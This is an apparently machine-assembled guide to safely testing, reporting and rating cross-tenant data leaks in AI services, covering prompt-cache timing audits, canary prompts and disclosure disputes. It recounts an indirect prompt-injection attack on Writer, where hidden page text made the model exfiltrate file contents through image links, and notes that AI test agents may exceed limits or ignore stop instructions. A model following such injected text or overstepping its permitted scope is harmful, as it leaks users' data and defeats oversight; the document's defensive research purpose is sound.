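Testing an AI assistant takes more care because the model can invent an answer. The tester must not type the marker into the second account, since the model may repeat it. Instead, the tester can use the first account to store a sentence giving the marker as the access phrase for a made-up project, then use the second account to ask for that project's access phrase. There are about $8 \times 10^{24}$ strings of 16 lower-case letters and digits, so a model that returns the right one did not guess it. If the model returns a wrong one, it probably made it up.

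Cross-tenant writes are riskier to test than reads, because another customer may receive what the tester planted. In a shared semantic cache, which reuses stored answers for similar questions, a false answer to a common question could reach real customers. Testers can make this much less likely by using a nonsense question that nobody else would ask.

Failing to reach the marker proves little, because the two accounts may be on different servers, or the flaw may be in a feature that trial accounts don't have.

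### When someone else's data appears

Sometimes a tester asks for their own marker and gets a stranger's invoice. The tester should stop without scrolling further, opening attachments or repeating the request to see whether it was a fluke. They should record the time, the request number and the kind of data ("one invoice, apparently another company's"), but not the contents. They should tell the vendor immediately, partly because legal deadlines may already be running and the access may itself count as a breach.

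Deleting the data takes some work because copies may remain in the browser cache, screen recordings, backups, traffic logs, and the product's chat history. Pasting the text into another AI assistant to ask whether it looks real discloses it to another company. Searching the web for names in the data is a further use of it, and is unnecessary because the vendor can check its own records.

When testers delete their copy of the data, the flaw becomes harder to prove, because a vendor that finds nothing in its logs may dismiss a report with no data attached. Some testers would rather keep a blurred screenshot, but Microsoft's rules require them to delete the data. Sending the request number immediately is safer, because the vendor can then preserve its logs before they expire.

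### Why listing record IDs goes too far

After opening one document, a tester may want to know how many others would open. A short script can try numbers 4813, 4814 and so on and print a total. Testers most often go too far here, because they want only a number and a bigger number makes the flaw look more serious.

A script that checks which records exist has to request each one, and the server usually sends the whole record in reply. In the vendor's logs, this looks the same as theft, and the vendor may have to treat every record the script touched as exposed. Saving only the IDs doesn't solve the problem, because an ID can contain a customer's name, which is also off limits under Microsoft's rules.

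The vendor can count the records in its own database. A tester can roughly estimate scale without opening any customer's documents by creating two test documents an hour apart. If the service numbers documents in sequence and the two numbers differ by 500, customers created about 500 documents in that hour. A third test account can show that the flaw isn't limited to one pair of tenants. When a tenant check is missing altogether, reading a second customer's record adds almost no evidence beyond the first, although repetition was informative in the Cloudflare Containers tests.

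An AI agent running the tests can exceed these limits before a person notices. It may treat the first proof as a reason to continue, and it may send whatever it finds to the company that runs its model. The person in charge should enforce the limits outside the agent by giving it logins for the test accounts only, capping its requests, and using a separate program to halt it when the marker appears. A written instruction to stop isn't enough, because the agent may misread or ignore it.

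### Timing tests on shared prompt caches

When accounts share a prompt cache, the second account can't read back a marker from the first, so the tester can only look for faster answers. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) presents a statistical test for this speed difference that needs only accounts the tester controls.

One account plays the victim and sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account, the attacker, sends a prompt that begins with the first 95% of those letters and measures how long the first token of the answer takes to arrive. For comparison, the researchers also time fresh random prompts, which can't be in the cache. They take 250 measurements of each kind in random order. The chance that two unrelated prompts share even their first 15 tokens is below $10^{-25}$, so the test doesn't pick up any real customer's prompt. The rule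 about stopping at the first success therefore matters less here, since the 250th measurement exposes no more of anyone's data than the first.

The null hypothesis is that the provider does not cache prompts between these two accounts, in which case both sets of times come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues compare the sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

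$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right]$$

$F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ is the share of the possible cache hits that the server answered within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ is the same share for the fresh prompts. The researchers report caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they tighten the threshold when they test the same provider several times. With 250 measurements of each kind, the usual approximation for the p-value is $e^{-250D^2}$, so $D$ has to reach about 0.27. The gap would be that large if, for example, the server had answered 60% of the possible hits by some time $t$ but only 33% of the fresh prompts.

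In September and October 2024, the researchers tested 17 providers for caching, first within one account, then between two users in one organisation, and finally between organisations. Where a provider had no organisations, they used two separate users for the last step. They found caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, all users of at least one model shared a cache. OpenAI's shared cache was for an embedding model. The caches for its chat model GPT-4o mini and for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were shared only within each organisation. Both companies had documented this, so the test gave the right answer in two cases that the researchers could check.

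The test is also cheap. Even the largest version, in which the victim sends each prompt 25 times, used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models tested. The test detected most of the shared caches after a single victim request. Detection took 25 requests for the OpenAI and Azure embedding models, possibly because those services spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

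A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek's service reported how many tokens of each prompt came from its cache, so the researchers knew they were getting cache hits, yet they found no difference in response times. DeepSeek did keep each user's cache separate, but the timing test could not have detected a shared cache.

In October 2024 Gu and colleagues reported their results to every provider where they had found caching and gave them 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, such as stopping cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

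A tester who finds a shared cache should report that customers share it and that an attacker can check guesses against it. The tester should claim that an attacker can read another customer's prompt only after demonstrating it. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts one token at a time and could not do it in practice. They couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single wrong guess spoils the rest of the extraction. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess into the cache. An earlier attack did extract prompts, but in a simulation without network delays, where the attackers could clear the cache between measurements. Even then, it took more than 200 measurements per token on average. The danger is greater when the attacker already knows most of the prompt, such as a standard form with a few personal details to fill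 in.

#### When a gateway merges the caches

Separating caches by organisation doesn't protect customers who reach the provider through a gateway. OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests to many model providers, by default with its own credentials. All those customers then look like one organisation to the provider, and $\mathit{id}$ in the earlier cache rule identifies OpenRouter instead of the customer.

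Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested this with separately registered accounts and a simulated victim. The tests ran from November 12 to December 8, 2025, and covered one model each from Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI, with 250 pairs of measurements for each arrangement. Fahey used the same threshold as Gu and colleagues but added another signal, the number of cached tokens that some providers report with each answer. These were the results when the victim and the attacker had different accounts:

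| Provider | Direct access | Through OpenRouter, with OpenRouter's credentials | Through OpenRouter, with each user's own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found ($p = 0.0083$) | Sharing, from reported cached tokens ($p = 0.0017$) | No sharing found ($p = 0.69$) |
| Fireworks | No sharing found ($p = 0.61$) | Sharing, from timing ($p = 4.1 \times 10^{-15}$) | No sharing found ($p = 0.61$) |
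| OpenAI | No sharing found ($p = 0.69$) | Cached tokens reported for 4.8% of requests ($p = 0.61$) | No sharing found ($p = 0.16$) |

The Groq row shows how misleading timing can be. Both its direct result and its result with OpenRouter's credentials would count as significant in many fields, but neither comes near the strict threshold. The cached-token counts distinguished the two. With direct access, Groq reported no cached tokens across accounts. Through OpenRouter, every request that came with a count had drawn more than 90% of the shared opening from the cache. Fahey's text gives the direct p-values as between 0.13 and 0.69, but Groq's was 0.0083.

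The OpenAI result is less clear. A rate of 4.8% is about 12 requests in 250, far below the majority that Fahey otherwise required before counting cached tokens as evidence. Still, the prompts were random, so even 12 hits are hard to explain unless the accounts sometimes shared a cache.

Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of the paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, which was still private. Fahey sent an invitation and got no reply.

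### Canaries and the Dragos study

A tester with two accounts has to know where to look for the marker. The tester can instead plant a canary, a unique secret or web address that serves as bait, and wait for someone to find and use it. This can reveal leaks at companies the tester has never heard of, without the tester having to read anyone else's data.

The security company Dragos ran a very large test of this kind from July to November 2026. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that Dragos researchers put canaries into about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including working keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could trace any use of a key to the prompt that contained it, and so to the model, gateway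 and privacy setting.

Dragos also tried to map where prompts went. Each request included a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Dragos also sent slightly malformed requests, which produced error messages. Each gateway wrapped the error it received inside its own, which exposed the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

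Dragos found attackers stealing prompts from three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys. Within hours, they tried some of the keys, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to add users. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the same providers were handling real customers' requests at the time. Dragos therefore concluded, without seeing any customer's prompts, that the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

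Dragos describes these cases as breaches of the providers and does not report that one tenant accessed another's data, so they aren't clearly cross-tenant flaws. The same bait would still reveal a cross-tenant leak if whoever received the text tried to use it.

#### What a canary can attribute

If someone uses a canary key, the prompt containing it leaked somewhere along its route or from the tester's own systems. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that every company on the route can see the whole prompt. One stolen key therefore doesn't show whether the gateway, the provider or a reseller behind the provider leaked it. A tester can narrow this down by sending different canaries over different routes. If keys sent to one provider consistently leak, regardless of the gateway, that provider is the likely source.

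The October theft is strong evidence by this standard, because Dragos had sent each key only once and only to that provider. It is less certain where inside the provider the theft happened. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies treats this as an interpretation, not a confirmed cause, which seems right. Copying requests on arrival would also explain why Zero Data Retention, a setting under which providers promise not to store prompts, could not protect the keys.

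A visit to a planted link is much weaker evidence than an attempt to use a key. The Chinese AI company MiniMax said on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests and opened some of them automatically. Its account covered requests marked for zero retention. If that is the full explanation, MiniMax handled those prompts in a way customers didn't expect, but nobody necessarily stole or read them. In Dragos's tests, large American providers also fetched links after a request.

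Later visits to a link can be more informative than the first. Dragos found that an unnamed Chinese lab had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of those prompts, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy, which an automatic scan at the time of the request can't explain.

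An outsider can't identify the three breached providers from any of this. On November 22, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models. But some of those withdrawals were precautionary, and neither company has said whether OpenRouter's three providers are the same as Dragos's. OpenRouter also said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

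An unused canary key doesn't prove that no data was stolen, because a thief can read a prompt without using the key in it. If many canary keys go unused, widespread, careless theft is less likely to have happened, but someone may still have targeted a particular customer's documents.

### A channel between ChatGPT accounts

Two sandboxes can be properly separated from each other and still connect to the same third machine. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported this kind of flaw in ChatGPT. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* describes how containers running code for different accounts could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. That service unintentionally let the containers pass data to one another.

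The two-account method suits this flaw well. A tester writes a random marker to the shared service from one account's container and looks for it from the other's. The tester owns both accounts, so there is no need to search through data other customers may have left there. The marker should be meaningless to anyone who finds it, and the tester should remove it afterwards if possible.

OffSeq's summary refers to different accounts but does not identify their owners, so it doesn't show whether Check Point controlled both. Testing the channel did not require a stranger's account, and a demonstration between two accounts is not evidence that an attacker reached a real customer. TechRadar's headline, *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, describes what an attack could have achieved.

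The attack had two parts, and each needs its own proof. The first was a channel created by broken isolation between accounts. The second, needed to steal email, was getting the victim's ChatGPT session to carry out hidden instructions with the victim's permissions, which is closer to prompt injection. A tester can demonstrate the second part safely using a victim account with a dummy mailbox. Proof of the channel alone is still worth reporting, but the tester shouldn't claim that they could read anyone's mail.

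### Where owned accounts fall short

The two-account method works when the tester can aim at a particular record, which the researchers who tested Cloudflare's Containers could not do. They could in principle have filled many disk blocks with their own markers and waited to get one back. If their markers made up a share $f$ of the free blocks and each draw were random, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ draws would be

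$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of the blocks contain the tester's own markers, the tester would need about 300 draws for a 95% chance of finding one, and nearly all of the other draws could contain somebody else's data. Continuing until a marker appears would therefore expose far more customers than stopping at the first block that belongs to someone else. It is better for the tester to use a program that checks for leftover data without displaying it, report the first hit, and ask the vendor to arrange a controlled test. The vendor can set aside a server where every tenant is a test account.

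Some flaws, such as bookkeeping mistakes in the KV cache, may appear only under heavy load. A tester who creates that load on a live service may disrupt it for everyone. If the vendor uses open-source software such as vLLM, the tester can run a private copy and act as every customer. This can prove that the bug exists in the open-source version, but the vendor may have changed the code or switched off the affected feature, so the tester still needs the vendor to confirm that its service is vulnerable.

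A hosted service can also change before the tester finishes. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*, the channel between ChatGPT accounts was no longer available when Check Point completed its report. OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the internal package server. This supports Check Point's account that the server existed, but it doesn't confirm what the server allowed.

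A researcher in that position can't repeat the test, and neither can anyone who doubts the result. The evidence is whatever the researcher recorded at the time and whatever logs the vendor still has. It is therefore worth sending a short first report with the request numbers and times as soon as the marker appears, even if the full explanation will take weeks.

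## Reporting the flaw and getting it confirmed

A vendor that receives a report of a cross-tenant flaw has to find the event in its logs and determine whether the reported text came from another customer. The reporter can make the event easy to find. Determining where the text came from is harder with AI products because a language model can invent text that looks just like a leaked document, and often no one can tell the two apart without the vendor's records.

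### What to put in the report

This is a report of a made-up test in which the tester owned both accounts:

```text
What happened:   The assistant in tenant 78 returned a marker that
                 I had stored only in tenant 77.
Accounts:        Tenants 77 and 78, both mine, separate organisations.
Marker stored:   1 December 2026, 09:02:11 UTC, in tenant 77.
Marker returned: 1 December 2026, 09:14:37 UTC, in tenant 78.
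Request ID:      req_5f2c81 (full request and response attached).
Model and route: Model shown as "Standard", web app, from Germany.
                 Memory, web search and connectors off.
Attempts:        Three. The third returned the marker and I stopped.
Others' data:    None seen.
Handling:        Marker still in place. I will remove it when you ask.
Plans:           No publication date. Nobody else has this report.
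```

The vendor can use the tenant numbers, times and request ID to find the reported activity. Times need seconds and a time zone because a busy service can handle thousands of requests a minute. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has a field for the version tested and accepts "unknown". For a hosted product, the time can stand in for the version because the vendor can look up which version it was running then.

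The access route matters because customers may reach the same model through a website, a programming interface (API) or another company's product, each of which can have its own caches and permission checks. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version, the route and the user's location to fix a flaw. The settings help the vendor rule out innocent explanations, such as the assistant remembering something from an earlier chat.

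Failed attempts belong in the report too. A success rate of one in three points to a different fault than one in 3,000, and a reviewer who knows the rate is low is less likely to give up after two tries. CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines* also recommend describing how the reporter found the flaw, which tools they used, and any deadline they have, such as a conference talk.

If a stranger's data turned up instead of a marker, the reporter knows only one of the two tenants. The report should give the kind of data, roughly how much of it the reporter saw, and which copies they have deleted. It should not include the data itself, because everyone handling the report would read it. The reporter should ask the vendor to preserve the conversation before they delete it from their chat history, since deleting it may remove the vendor's copy too.

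The report's title should describe what happened, for example "answer contained another company's invoice", without naming a cause, because guessing that it was prompt injection could put the report out of scope.

### What the reporting forms ask

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, mostly as they stood in 2025. Some belong to AI developers. Others belong to public bodies, such as CISA, the US government's cyber-security agency, or to organisations that collect AI incidents, such as the non-profit MITRE. These six show the range:

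| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Accepts anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA's incident form | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, was the only other system to accept anonymous reports. That leaves few options for a tester who isn't sure the test was legal.

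Even a long form can miss details a vendor needs. Most of the 12 systems collected only the model's name, or left the version and access route to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities. A reporter who fills in only the required boxes may leave out the details that would let the vendor find the event.

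Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Reporters wanted short forms because long ones put people off, but recipients wanted more detail. Their tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to satisfy both. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and uses opening questions to hide those that don't apply. One optional field takes a session identifier, which the vendor can use to retrieve the relevant logs. This may be the most useful field for a cross-tenant flaw, but a reporter in a hurry could skip it.

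FLARE-AI can send one report to many developers, agencies and incident databases, which saves a lot of work when a jailbreak affects several companies' models. But until a cross-tenant flaw is fixed, the reporter should choose only the vendor and, if necessary, a coordinator, because each extra recipient makes it more likely that the method will leak. FLARE-AI also lets reporters download the report without sending it to anyone. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool speeds up triage.

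### When a leak looks like an invention

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a contract and gets a stranger's name, date of birth and diagnosis. The answer would look the same to the user whether the model made up the details or got them from another customer's file, its training data, a web search or a file that a colleague had shared.

The user can check whether the output came from their own uploads, settings or connected accounts, but this can't rule out that the model made it up. Precise details don't show that the data is real either, because a model can write a consistent medical record for a patient who doesn't exist.

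#### The ChatGPT case

Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher who runs a programming school, ran into this problem with ChatGPT. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes using the product normally and receiving detailed information that had not come from Uzonyi's account or uploads and appeared to include a patient's diagnostic records.

Uzonyi reported this to OpenAI through the bounty platform Bugcrowd as a failure to keep users' data separate. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible", said it contained too little information to replicate the finding, and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed a second report insisting the data was real, and the programme marked it as a duplicate. A third report began "URGENT" and described a critical data breach "via Prompt Injection". Uzonyi now says no injection was involved and treats the label as a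 mistake in terminology.

The programme then reopened the closed report, explaining that a broader internal review had confirmed the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". It rated the report P1, the top priority on Bugcrowd's scale, paid $2,000 and marked the flaw as resolved. Uzonyi's chronology doesn't show whether the third report prompted the review.

When Uzonyi asked about publication, OpenAI replied that its analysis after the fix was still under way. It allowed Uzonyi to say only that they had submitted a report and received an award. A fuller account has since appeared on Bugcrowd.

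That account contradicts itself on the most important point. Its abstract describes the text as "later confirmed by the vendor to be authentic session and file data" from another user. Further on, it says OpenAI did not confirm this. The two sides' positions, both taken from Uzonyi's account, are as follows:

| Question | What Uzonyi asserts | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|---|
| What was the text? | Another user's real data, including health information | Unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information"; no confirmation that it was personal or belonged to another user |
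| What caused it? | Possibly a cache mix-up or a document search without its user filter | A technical issue that occurred in narrow conditions; no published cause |
| How did OpenAI validate the issue? | Probably by comparing the text with its records | Through an internal review; no published method |
| Is it fixed? | Uzonyi relies on OpenAI's word | Yes |

The rating and the payment suggest that isolation did fail, since a vendor would hardly rate an ordinary hallucination as critical and pay for it. But they don't prove it. A bug that lost the user's own file, for example, could lead the model to invent the contents, and OpenAI could also describe that as a technical issue it had fixed, though the top rating would be surprising for such a bug.

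The missing search filter seems the better fit of Uzonyi's two possible causes, because the text reportedly had the structure of an uploaded file. But a cache mix-up could also have exposed text from a file, and Uzonyi ran no controlled tests to distinguish the two.

#### Why failure to reproduce proves little

Reviewers can confirm many bugs by reproducing them. With the missing tenant check in the document service, for example, the same request returns the same document from another tenant every time. A leak from a shared cache is harder to confirm this way because repeating the prompt often doesn't reproduce it.

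If a fault affects one request in 10,000 and each attempt to reproduce it is independent, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is $0.9999^{50}$, or 99.5%. They would probably also fail if the model had invented the text, so the failures barely help to distinguish a real leak from invented text. A reviewer who put the chance of a real leak at 10% before the attempts should still put it at almost 10% afterwards. Getting the text again wouldn't prove a leak either, because a model can repeat something it invented or memorised.

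The vendor should therefore check the reported text against its own records before closing the report, starting with names, dates and diagnostic codes because it can search for them. Uzonyi proposes much the same rule and argues that such details should trigger the check when they are consistent, partly because a model would be unlikely to make them up so coherently. Uzonyi underestimates how well models can make up consistent details.

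#### How to check the records

1. Use the request ID to retrieve everything the server gave the model, including the prompt, files, search results and passages from the document index. If another tenant's text is there without permission, the vendor has confirmed the leak and can see which component fetched it.
2. If the text isn't there, look for its distinctive details in other tenants' data, starting with tenants whose requests ran on the same machine around that time. Text left in a KV cache, as in Cloudflare's Workers AI leak, can reach an answer without appearing in the logged prompt.
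3. Check whether the text appears on the public web or in the model's training data. A match may explain the output without a failure of isolation, unless the vendor trained the model on other customers' private data.
4. If nothing matches, record which data and dates the search covered, and close the report as "no match found". Reopen it if a similar report arrives.

One matching detail can be a coincidence. If a vendor stores 10 million invoices under different eight-digit numbers, an invented eight-digit number has roughly a 10% chance of matching one of them. A name, a date and an invoice number that all match the same record are much stronger evidence.

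A failed search is weaker evidence than a match because the customer may have deleted the file, the vendor may not have kept the prompt, or the model may have reworded the text. The fourth step therefore doesn't conclude that the output was a hallucination.

#### What the check costs and who may do it

Uzonyi doesn't estimate how much work this takes. Retrieving one logged request should take little if the report includes its ID. Searching every tenant's files takes a lot of work and is intrusive, and it may be impossible if customers encrypt their data with keys the vendor doesn't hold. Vendors already flooded with AI-assisted reports can't run the full search for each one, but they can routinely retrieve the logged request and search tenants' files only for reports that remain credible afterward.

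The first step could be worthwhile even if few such reports are real. If one in 100 is real and each lookup takes an hour, the vendor spends about 100 hours to find a leak. That seems reasonable when the flaw may be exposing many customers.

The bounty platform's reviewers usually can't confirm that a report contains another user's data. Bugcrowd provides triage for OpenAI's programme, but its staff work for a different company and shouldn't be able to browse ChatGPT users' conversations. They should forward any credible report of exposed data to the vendor instead of closing it because the prompt didn't work a second time. Uzonyi recommends a separate queue for these reports, handled by a reviewer with access to the vendor's logs.

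That reviewer may have to read confidential data to find out whether someone else has already seen it. The vendor should limit the job to a few trained employees, record what they open, and confirm that its customer contracts allow the access. For the wider search, a program can look for the details and return only the tenant and record number, so nobody has to read unrelated files.

### Two reports to Writer

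The company Writer sells an AI platform that businesses use to draft documents and run agents. In 2023 it received a report that it refused to treat as a security issue. Another report led to a fix before the flaw became public in 2026.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) describes the first, which the security company found with the researcher Kai Greshake. Writer let users add a web page as a source for a document. The researchers hid instructions on a page as white text on a white background. When a user added the page, the model followed the instructions and displayed an image from the attacker's server. The image's web address contained text from the user's private file, so the browser sent that text to the attacker when it loaded the image.

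Writer had restricted which sites could supply images, but its list allowed any address on Amazon's CloudFront service, where an attacker could also rent space. The researchers demonstrated the attack with a file of made-up names, salaries and social security numbers. The attack used prompt injection to expose the user's own data, so it was not a cross-tenant flaw in the strict sense.

PromptArmor sent videos to Writer's technology chief and security team on November 29, 2023. Writer asked for more detail the same day, which PromptArmor provided. PromptArmor then followed up twice, including with a new video with a voiceover. On December 5, Writer replied, "We do not consider this to be a security issue", saying that real customer accounts couldn't access websites. PromptArmor answered that paid accounts had the same flaw and that it was writing a public post. It heard nothing more and published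 on December 15.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2023), in *15th December 2023*, called the refusal "a huge failure" and blamed it partly on how hard prompt injection is to understand. On December 18 he added that the leak appeared to be fixed. PromptArmor learned the next day that Writer no longer displayed such images or clickable links. Writer may have started the change before the post came out, but if so, it hadn't told the researchers.

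Other vendors disagreed at the time about whether to fix similar flaws. Google had promptly fixed one in its Bard chatbot, while OpenAI had classed the image problem as "won't fix", according to PromptArmor. Embrace the Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business* describes a report to Amazon on December 4, 2023, the day before Writer's refusal. Amazon was working on a fix a week later and began replacing web addresses in its assistant's answers with a notice. The novelty of prompt injection may help explain Writer's reply, but Google and Amazon acted despite it.

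The second flaw, WriteOut, was much closer to an ordinary web vulnerability. According to The Hacker News' *Sandbox Security*, Sand Security found that previews of Writer's AI agents could leak session tokens, the secrets that keep users logged in. An attacker only had to get someone in another organisation to click a link. Sand Security told the outlet that an outsider could take over any Writer organisation this way.

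With the stolen session, the attacker could read the victim's private chats and documents and access the credentials for the victim's language models. If the victim was an administrator, the attacker could also gain administrative control. Writer had already patched the flaw when The Hacker News reported it on July 7, 2026.

The type of flaw probably helped Sand Security. Every SaaS vendor recognises the takeover of another company's account as a security violation, whereas in 2023 a vendor could still regard an assistant that followed instructions on a web page as a product limitation. But the two reports were more than two years apart and Writer had also changed in that time, so they aren't enough to tell how much the type of flaw mattered.

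Writer's rules for researchers, *Vulnerability disclosure program* (2024), are dated January of that year, the month after PromptArmor's post. They set a target of three business days for a first response, but none for triage or repair. Writer may not accept a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the flaw. The rules also forbid discussing even resolved flaws without Writer's consent, so PromptArmor's post would have broken them had they applied in 2023.

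### When the vendor refuses or stops replying

Vendors usually give a reason when they reject a report, and the reporter should answer that reason first. Writer's reason was a factual claim, and testing it from a paid account was the right way to answer it. If a vendor says it can't reproduce a leak, the reporter should resend the request ID and ask whether anyone compared the output with the logs. If the vendor rejects the report as prompt injection, the reporter can explain which tenant boundary failed and discuss the injection later.

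A request for "proof of impact" is riskier, because the reporter may feel pressure to collect more of other people's data. They can instead offer to demonstrate the flaw between two test accounts or ask the vendor to count the exposed records. Appealing in the original thread is usually better than filing a new report, which the vendor may close as a duplicate, as happened to Uzonyi.

The first reviewer's decision isn't always final. In August 2024, Slack told PromptArmor that there was insufficient evidence of a flaw in its AI assistant, then announced a patch two days later, according to SC Media. Slack had pointed out that all members of a workspace could search its public channels. PromptArmor praised Slack's team for responding promptly and trying to understand the problem. If the security team won't reconsider, the reporter can ask the bounty platform to mediate, or can contact the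 vendor's privacy office, which may have its own duty to investigate exposed personal data.

Silence doesn't necessarily mean refusal. CERT/CC's *Somebody stops replying* attributes it mostly to shifting priorities and recommends that reporters keep trying.

#### Bringing in a coordinator

If the vendor still doesn't act, the reporter can turn to a coordinator. The reporter needn't wait for a refusal if they can't reach the vendor or if several vendors share the flaw. But a coordinator adds little when only one vendor is involved and it is making progress.

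Reporters in the United States must now choose between two systems. French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, reports that CISA launched its own platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17 to replace the one CERT/CC had hosted for it since 2020. Reporters can still contact CERT/CC through its form, but since November 17 they have had to use VINCE-NT if they want CISA to act.

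CERT/CC normally expects the reporter to have tried to contact the vendor first. It usually answers within 24 to 48 hours, but it declines many requests, including those with weak evidence or a low severity score. Products with few users tend to score low, so CERT/CC may decline a report about a small SaaS company even if the flaw exposes all of its customers. A coordinator also can't search the vendor's logs, so it may be no more able than the reporter to tell a leak from a hallucination. The main advantage of a coordinator is that the vendor may find it harder to ignore than the reporter.

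Reporters can use a pseudonym on CERT/CC's form. CERT/CC shares their contact details with the vendor by default, so reporters who don't want this should say so. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, written for the older platform, warns that anonymous reporters can take less part in discussing a case.

Before contacting a coordinator, the reporter should check the terms they have agreed to. Microsoft, for example, bans telling third parties, so a reporter who does so could lose the bounty and perhaps the safe harbour. Vendors could avoid this conflict by naming an acceptable coordinator in their policies. In July 2026, CISA and partner agencies published a guide to disclosure programmes that covers online services as well as installed software. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure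 Programs* (2026), the guide recommends outside coordinators to supplement a vendor's own programme or even replace it.

#### Publishing without the vendor's agreement

CERT/CC aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, though it may agree to a different date. It considers reporters the owners of their information and free to publish it at any time, but this view doesn't release them from a vendor's terms or a confidentiality agreement.

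If CERT/CC declines the case and the vendor still won't respond, the reporter may consider publishing alone. CERT/CC recommends warning the vendor first, ideally with a draft of what will be published. This gives the vendor time to prepare and sometimes clears up a technical misunderstanding. CERT/CC cites a 2015 post about a Minecraft flaw as a case where a quick warning would have helped.

The post should give customers enough detail to understand and reduce the risk, but not a complete working attack. After PromptArmor's post, Writer's customers could protect themselves by not adding unfamiliar web pages as sources. Customers exposed through a shared cache can do little except stop using the feature or keep sensitive data out of it. For that kind of flaw, the reporter should name the affected feature and the kind of data at risk, but withhold the prompts, timings and account settings that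 trigger the leak.

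## Rating the severity of access across tenants

Once a vendor has confirmed a flaw, it has to rate the flaw's severity. The rating influences how quickly engineers fix the flaw, how much the bounty pays and how customers read the advisory. Vendors usually start with CVSS, a standard formula that turns the properties of a vulnerability into a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident response teams, maintains CVSS and labels scores of 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

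CVSS handles cross-tenant flaws poorly because analysts can disagree about whether another tenant's data lies inside or outside the vulnerable system, and the calculation doesn't include the number of exposed tenants. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, but many public records still use version 3.1, so people who rate these flaws need to understand both.

### A worked score in version 3.1

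In CVSS 3.1, an analyst chooses values for eight metrics. Two of them, Privileges Required and Scope, cause most of the difficulty in rating cross-tenant access. Privileges Required is None if the attacker needs no account, Low if an ordinary user's rights are enough, and High if the attacker needs something like an administrator's control of the whole component. Scope is Changed if the flaw harms something under a different "security authority", the mechanism that decides who may access what, and Unchanged otherwise.

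Take the document service with the missing tenant check, where any logged-in user can read other tenants' documents but can't alter them. CVSS writes the chosen values as a vector:

```text
CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N
```

The attacker works over the network (AV:N), faces no special obstacles (AC:L), has an ordinary account (PR:L) and needs no help from another user (UI:N). Scope is Unchanged (S:U). The loss of confidentiality is high (C:H), and nothing happens to the integrity or availability of the service. FIRST assigns a constant to each value, which gives:

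$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times 0.56 = 3.595$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.62 \times 0.85 = 2.835$$

The sum is 6.430. FIRST always rounds up to the next tenth, so the flaw scores 6.5, which is Medium.

If the analyst changes only Scope, the impact formula changes, the constant for Low privileges rises from 0.62 to 0.68, and the total gets a multiplier:

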